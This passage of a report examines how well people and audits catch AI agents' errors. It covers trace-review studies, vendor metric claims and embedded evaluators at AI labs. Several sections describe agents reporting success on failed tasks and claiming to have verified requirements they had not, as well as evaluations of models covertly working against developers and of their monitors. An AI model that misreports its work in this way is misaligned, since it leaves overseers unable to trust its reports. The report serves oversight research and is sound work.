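In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the cart held three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The agent guessed the child's admission price at the aquarium for six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. One had been prompted by Magentic-UI, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

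These counts reflect the person and the agent working together. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and no comparison group worked without a trace, so the study can't show how many errors the trace helped people prevent. It does show that people can notice a problem and still end up with a wrong result.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and people could still open the full trace.

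- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification display was a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by a list of assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge answers that the agent had already produced.

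| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. The refund agent's flowchart would read "read email, find order, check policy, send payment, reply" whether the agent refunded the kettle or the coffee machine. A specification would help more if it listed the assumption that the customer meant the more expensive order, but a person or some software would first have to recognise that the agent had assumed this.

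### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace, so clicking a requirement took the reader to the evidence for it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

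The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures how far apart two averages are compared with how much individual scores vary. For two separate groups of scores,

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2-2)-1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and the part in brackets is a correction for small samples. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. The difference is 1.18 and the standard deviation is 1.34, which gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

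| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per answer when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

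The intervals are wide, and the first three include zero, so the gains in speed and accuracy could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

The published averages imply that people caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the old one, 13 of 24 in each case. The four-point rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

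The new display also made people's confidence less useful for finding wrong approvals. With the old display, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a manager could have sent the least confident approvals for a second look. With the new display, it averaged 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Each average for wrong answers is based on only 11 missed errors, but the result is a clear example of false reassurance.

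The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a tick. A vendor could avoid this by checking each requirement against the system of record. The study may also have missed a real difference between the displays, because many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves. Several said they would want a lighter check in everyday life.

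### Where checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked each step people took to check a coding agent's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

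Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. One task was to total members' bills, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

| How the review ended | Silent defects |
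|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| The person fixed it some other way | 2 |

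In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the supplied checks required, but they tested something specific to the task in only 40 (56%). Choosing what to test was the weakest step, and it accounted for most of the failures. In those 40 cases, people produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26, so each later step succeeded at least 85% of the time.

Asking the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk counted as a general check. A clerk does much the same by rereading the refund trace, seeing that every step completed and asking the agent whether it is sure. The useful question is whether the customer has another order that fits the complaint better.

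People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the gap overstates the difference in checking. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke rate and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups of tasks, so a buyer that used them to measure its reviewers' diligence would learn little about whether the reviewers were catching errors.

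### Confidence and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the silent defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of how sure they were, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A shop could learn more by asking its clerk "Did you check this one as carefully as usual?" than "How sure are you?" Comparing different clerks' ratings would be less useful, because people who generally rated themselves higher didn't check more.

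A larger experiment found a similar gap in a narrower task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

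Adding a plain-English explanation of the assertion did not help the programmers overall. They made worse judgements with inaccurate or incomplete explanations than with accurate ones, yet those flawed explanations raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The programmers read single lines of code rather than traces, but a clerk does something similar when checking "order matches the email" against the email. The clerk can't rely on the agent's confidence instead, because agents are also often overconfident about their own work.

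### Visible failures, practice and feedback

People may check an agent's work more carefully just after they see it fail. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The researchers suggest that a single success may be enough to restore people's trust.

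Fading alertness can't fully explain those figures. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round had no fresh warning, yet they fixed 39%, well above the 9%. Only six people had the correct task in between, too few to show how long the effect of a failure lasts. Fix rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

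There is better evidence that people can improve quickly. Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three, and between rounds the researchers showed them which of their first three solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they chose their checks better and were more likely to recognise a defect when the evidence appeared. Practice may explain some of this, since everyone received feedback before the second round. Their confidence hardly changed, so they were no better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

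### How people review agents at work

Experienced users put in much of their effort before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents for their jobs, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers wrote standing instructions, listed commands the agent must not run, drafted plans with the agent and divided work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers think this was because the small tasks made watching seem unnecessary.

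The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. They took shortcuts by trusting the agent's plan and relying on passing tests. They also skimmed the agent's output, stated reasons and summary for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Every silent defect in the Python experiment would have got past a developer who relied on passing tests. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is even riskier, because people check its work least where they are least able to judge it. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and told the interviewers "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". A much stricter developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

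Developers also found reviewing tiring for reasons a better display might not fix. Code they hadn't written was harder to read, and when they asked the agent to correct one fault, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. The interviews, held in the summer of 2025, can't show how many errors developers missed by taking shortcuts. But the developers were skilled and checking work in their own field, so other employees may well rely on shortcuts at least as much.

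Someone who reads only the agent's final report sees very little of the run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report typically mentioned about one action in eleven. A useful summary has to leave out most steps. More worryingly, the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a developer can't treat a report that mentions few actions as a sign of trouble.

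Reading a whole trace is seldom realistic either. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

In the fruit-fly laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, the lead researcher used a simple graph to check part of an agent's work. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. Since a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, the researcher plotted the positions of both leg tips over time. If the two lines rose and fell together, something had gone wrong before the labelling began.

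The graph was quick to read because the researcher knew how flies walk, but it couldn't reveal every error. Python and MATLAB are both programming languages used for analysis, but Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame of video, yet the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

### Displays that did raise accuracy

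Two studies from 2026 found that a better display helped people understand traces. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduced VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real traces, half with VibeTrace and half with an ordinary text log. They got 95% of the questions right with VibeTrace, compared with 76% with the log, and took an average of 44 seconds per question instead of 100. Both differences were large and consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

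Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement with eight people in *AgentGUI*. Their display raised accuracy from 80% to 93% and cut the average time per question from 145 seconds to 90. One very low score with the older display contributed to the gain in accuracy. Participants answered factual questions, such as what files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time.

Both results are good evidence that layout matters once someone knows what to ask. People in these studies knew what to look for from the questions they were given, but most reviews of silent defects failed at the step of working that out. VibeTrace also marks failed steps in red. In one example, a user opened three red steps, read the agent's summary and learned that the agent had not had permission to save its files. Red marking would help the shop find out why a refund had crashed, but the trace of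 the £400 refund would contain no red steps.

Live supervision can also improve results, though it can narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading defaults and hidden terms. Supervision helped partly because people often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on interpreting the agent's actions and could miss manipulative features outside its path. Similarly, a clerk following the refund agent's steps may not check an order the agent never opened.

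### From one run to thousands

An administrator may have thousands of runs to review, unlike the people in these experiments. One person would need 614 hours to review 10,000 runs at 221 seconds each, the average with the faster Microsoft display. Reviewing a random 500 would take about 31 hours. If 2% of runs had failed, that sample would contain about ten failures, and a reviewer who caught 54% of them would find five or six.

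Reviewers at work may catch even fewer errors than participants in the last Microsoft study, where half the answers were wrong, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The participants also knew that their job was to judge correctness, and they had no queue of other cases. But they were new to the displays and often to the subject, so a refund clerk who sees the same few kinds of request every day might do better. The improvement between rounds in the Python study also suggests that even a little feedback could help.

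The studies also used tasks very different from refunds, such as writing code or answering questions from the web. A reviewer can often check a refund faster by comparing two or three records. An administrator can also compare many runs and may notice a change that no single trace would show, such as the average refund doubling after an update. None of these studies tested that kind of monitoring.

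Knowledge of the work itself may be harder to supply. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These figures are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable connection with success. An administrator who oversees agents in customer service, finance and recruitment may know the dashboard well but still be a beginner at most of the work it displays.

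## Who checks the figures that vendors report?

An administrator who oversees thousands of runs can open only a few of them and has to trust the vendor's figures for the rest. Investors have a similar problem with company accounts. They can't count the stock in the warehouse themselves, so they usually rely on an auditor. An auditor helps only if they can detect a false figure and someone is then required to act on it.

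### Auditing as ritual

In the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America began to spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Power argues that auditors often examine an organisation's controls instead of its work. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital ward has a procedure for recording infections without finding out how many patients caught one. The ward then has good reason to improve its paperwork, and the audit can reassure everyone without making patients safer.

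In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to critics of *The Audit Society* with a theory of the audit trail, in which keeping records for an auditor helps shape the organisation that keeps them.

Audit theatre is checking that looks like verification but has no real chance of finding or correcting faults. A genuine check can also miss faults, so to tell the two apart it helps to ask who chose the measure, who can recompute it, and what happens when the result is bad.

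On most dashboards, the vendor chooses the measure. Intercom counts a customer's silence as a resolution, and Zendesk added a category in 2026 that would raise the shop's rate by almost 12 points. The shop can recompute a resolution rate by comparing conversations with its ledger, but it would need the formula to recompute Microsoft's risk score for an agent.

Intercom charges the shop less when the resolution rate is low. But if the shop finds that 120 of its 700 reported resolutions were wrong, the dashboard does not oblige Intercom to correct the rate or pay for the refunds.

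### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model presents as fact. Both limits equal one in 100,000, so a hospital would have needed Pieces' definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know what either rate counted.

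A hospital could hardly have confirmed for itself that the rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000 summaries. If reviewers check $n$ random summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. They would therefore have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

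A much smaller sample could have cast doubt on the claim. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a review of 10,000 summaries would find two or more severe errors only about once in 200 attempts. But reviewers would need the vendor's definition of a severe error to know which errors to count.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces, alleging that the company's advertised error rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and that the company had recently announced producing more than 5.4 million summaries. Even at the advertised limit, that many summaries could contain 54 severe errors.

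No court ruled on the allegation. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate and said it had made no financial settlement. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement would last five years and that the attorney general could end it after one.

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that Pieces must define its metrics clearly in its advertising. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company can instead have a third-party auditor substantiate its claims. Publishing the definitions is cheaper and would at least let a hospital count the same errors in its own records.

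### A warning score that hospitals could test

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, also supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

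| Stays at the Michigan hospital | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about one in eight of its alerts was correct. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may also explain part of the gap between their figures. Neither explanation would have helped a hospital that had switched the model on and relied on the advertised figure.

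Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 another Michigan study found that the original model did little better than guessing when the researchers used only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from records of what doctors were already doing, such as ordering tests. Similarly, a dashboard flag that appears after an employee has questioned a refund could look accurate even though it came too late to warn anyone.

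Michigan could recompute Epic's figure because it had its own record of which patients developed sepsis. Other hospitals had such records too, but an evaluation takes specialist staff, and a hospital that has already bought the software gains little by proving that it doesn't work.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote has to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city, rather than the vendor, chose the main measure:

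$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

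For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for only 18 and notices to candidates for only 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because an employer that published nothing may have used no such tool, or may have decided that its tool didn't influence decisions enough to count.

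The city had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city agency's handling of complaints. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors looked at 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations, whereas the agency had found one. The 17 were not proven, but the gap suggests that companies had little reason to expect enforcement.

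An agency that relies on complaints will also hear least about employers that hide the tool, because their applicants don't know there is anything to complain about. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

### Disputed compliance certificates

Software buyers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on the vendor's security controls. The start-up Delve sold software to help prepare these reports and other compliance documents faster. In March 2026, an anonymous newsletter accused Delve of faking them.

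DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that Delve produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used firms that approved the results without real checks. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, on a site that advertises a competitor, says the accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports, and that Delve later left the start-up programme Y Combinator. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several customers said they were moving to rivals.

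None of these accounts describes a finding by a court or regulator. Similar wording is weak evidence either way, since honest auditors use templates too. The rate at which an auditor finds faults would be more revealing. Suppose genuine audits find at least one exception in 5% of companies. An auditor would then have less than a 1% chance of finding no exceptions at 100 clients in a row, so a buyer could reasonably ask a firm with such a record how it does its tests.

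IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that bought certificates may also be liable if the certificates turn out to be worthless. These companies would have passed a false assurance to their own customers, even if they believed it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these checks for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would. The Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the buyer a "deployer".

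| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risk and monitoring | For most systems, which fields each entry must contain |
| 13 | Vendor | Give the buyer instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, oversight measures and how to use the logs | Which accuracy measure the vendor uses |
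| 14 | Vendor, and the buyer for measures it has to carry out | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | How many errors those people have to catch |
| 26 | Buyer | Follow the instructions, appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep logs under its control for at least six months | How much of the work the overseers should check |

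Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But awareness may not change behaviour much, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment relied on their automatic aid despite knowing it could be wrong.

The six-month minimum for logs is also short. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the incidents in its own security tests. A buyer that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence of an unnoticed failure before anyone looked for it.

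For hiring and most other listed uses, the vendor assesses its own system against the Act's requirements before selling it. National authorities can later investigate and impose fines, but no independent party has to recompute the accuracy figure before the buyer sees it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A buyer should therefore check which date applies to its own use before relying on any of these duties.

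### Who takes the blame

A law or company policy that puts a person in charge of watching an agent also creates someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argued, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where operators received much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them.

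A clerk who approves 40 proper refunds and then the £400 one is in a similar position. The log will show the clerk's name and the time of the approval, but probably not that the clerk had 20 seconds per case or that the screen displayed only the order the agent had chosen. Even if the log is accurate, people who rely on it can blame the clerk unfairly.

Sometimes the person watching is at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention and also criticised Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

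Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate outputs, make the customer responsible for reviewing them, and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. At Intercom's price, 700 resolutions a month cost about $8,300 a year. If a shop paying that much lost £500,000 because its agent leaked the customer database, it would recover only a tiny part of the loss under such a cap. A clause requiring human review may also weaken the shop's claim, since the vendor can argue that the clerk should have caught the error.

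The vendor has a case for some of these terms, because it can't know every shop's refund policy and the buyer decides how much money the agent may send. That argument is much weaker for faults in the dashboard itself, such as an error in a rate that the vendor defined and calculated.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Buyers can check refunds against a ledger, but they can't check an AI developer's claims about how it trained a model or what the model did inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside assessors access similar to an employee's. The programmes they announced over the next two months test claims about models and safeguards, but don't verify the resolution rates or quality scores on customers' dashboards.

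On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

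| Assessor | Host | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk, including how far AI speeds up the company's research | Anthropic can redact confidential findings |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour and the monitors that should catch it | The first phase covers one large training run |
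| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests measure deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

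Critics think the access falls well short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. An assessor who read those messages could learn of a problem that nobody had thought to include in the scope. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

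Evaluators' financial ties are another difficulty. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its recent assessment at Anthropic, though it used free computing credits, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI and so has an interest in companies continuing to trust it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent work.

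### What METR could correct

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of what an outside check can achieve than the new programmes, most of which have yet to publish results. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR (2026) later found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-automated research, and expected the company to change the public version.

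The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review from October 2026, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. But readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company has ever vetoed one unless the reviewer is free to tell them.

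METR, which had much deeper access, found a more serious problem. In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

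The public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is below two. It was still misleading, because the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap between the estimate and two. A dashboard could mislead in the same way by marking an agent green for "under 2% errors" when the estimate is 1.97% and the true rate could easily be 3%. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

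Readers can't repeat most of METR's analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's team found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was able to say where the redactions mattered. A second opinion from people who saw the evidence is much better than the company's word alone, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

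### How published figures create liability

Weak reporting rules can still be useful because they put claims on record. Texas could challenge Pieces because the company had advertised a number. METR could identify an understatement because Anthropic had published an estimate that METR could compare with a private version. If a vendor says only that its agent is "reliable", a buyer will struggle to prove the claim false.

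Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits on 23 November 2026 that use the safety claims of SpaceX and related companies against them. The states allege that Grok, an AI chatbot, produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, explains that Virginia's single count alleges misrepresentation and concealment, so the state's case relies on the difference between what the companies said about their safeguards and what the product did. The allegations are untested and concern consumers rather than business customers.

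Investors have brought many more cases. The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 US securities class actions, filed between 2021 and early 2026, that alleged false or misleading statements about AI. Filings rose from nine in 2023 to 23 in 2024, then fell to 21 in 2025. The counts don't show how many claims were justified, and the rise may partly reflect that companies made far more statements about AI in those years.

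It is hard to show that the threat of a lawsuit makes vendors more honest, because nobody can count the false claims they decided not to make. Suppose an inflated success rate would bring a vendor £200,000 in extra profit, and being caught would cost £1 million. Lying would be profitable on average if the chance of being caught were below 20%. If few buyers recompute the rate, even a large penalty may not deter vendors.

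Liability can also make companies vaguer. After the Pieces settlement, another vendor might drop its error rate from its advertising and leave hospitals with less to check. A legal duty to publish a defined measure prevents that, provided companies can't decide for themselves whether it applies, as they often could in New York.

When one buyer recomputes a figure, the result can help every other buyer of the same product. Michigan's test of the sepsis model helped hospitals across the country because the researchers published it. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests, so a shop that discovered a false resolution rate might have to keep the finding to itself.

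## What can buyers add to make failures easier to catch?

A buyer that can't get a vendor's figures independently verified can still check its own agent's work. In the first refund example, the shop caught only about 13% of failures because it lost some at each step of logging, flagging, noticing and stopping them. A buyer can improve any of these steps. The evidence is strongest for comparing an agent's work with independent records. Random sampling is supported by simple probability, airports have long used planted errors with mixed results, and better contract terms are so far only a recommendation.

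### Checking payments against what customers asked for

A program can compare every payment in the provider's ledger with the refund the customer was due. This mainly raises the share of failures that are flagged, because a wrong refund causes a mismatch even when it causes no software error.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested a check of this kind on a data-storage service. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds. Before each run, the researchers specified what the service would have to show if the copy had arrived. A separate program looked for that evidence every three seconds and didn't rely on the agent's own report. In 21 of 56 runs, the agent reported success on a task that had missed its deadline. Checking the service once, when the agent reported, would have caught 20 of those 21 failures. Some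 agents gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal code. The service accepted the request and its health indicators stayed green, but the file never reached the site.

A single check can also reject an action that succeeded, because a change may take time to appear. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore gives its checks three possible results (true, false and unknown) and warns that an over-strict check can trigger needless retries. A shop that treated every pending refund as a failure could refund people twice. Its program should keep checking until a deadline, perhaps five working days for a card refund, and send anything still unknown to a clerk.

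The expected result needs to come from a source other than the agent. If a customer wants £40 back for a kettle but the agent refunds £400 for a coffee machine and reports that amount, its report will still match the ledger. The shop could have customers pick the damaged item from their past orders on a returns form. The program would then have the expected amount, £40, before the agent acted.

Agents' own checks are a poor substitute. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in every report the agent wrote that it had verified all the requirements. The agents couldn't see the test the researchers would apply, so they had to invent their own. Human approval of a report doesn't help if the person checks only the wording. In an example from *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking agents, a reviewer approved an agent's statement that the bank's claim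 on a customer's property "has been released" when the agent had only asked for the release.

A program that checks only for the right payment can miss an extra one. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares everything an operation changes with everything the buyer's software approved, before the database makes the changes permanent. In one example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. Checking only the invoice would miss the notification. On 206 public business tasks, the system blocked every incorrect change the researchers tried and allowed every correct one, though they chose the faults themselves. It works best with a database that can hold a change for inspection. A payment is harder to reverse once it reaches a customer's bank, so a shop should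 compare the amount with what was approved before it pays.

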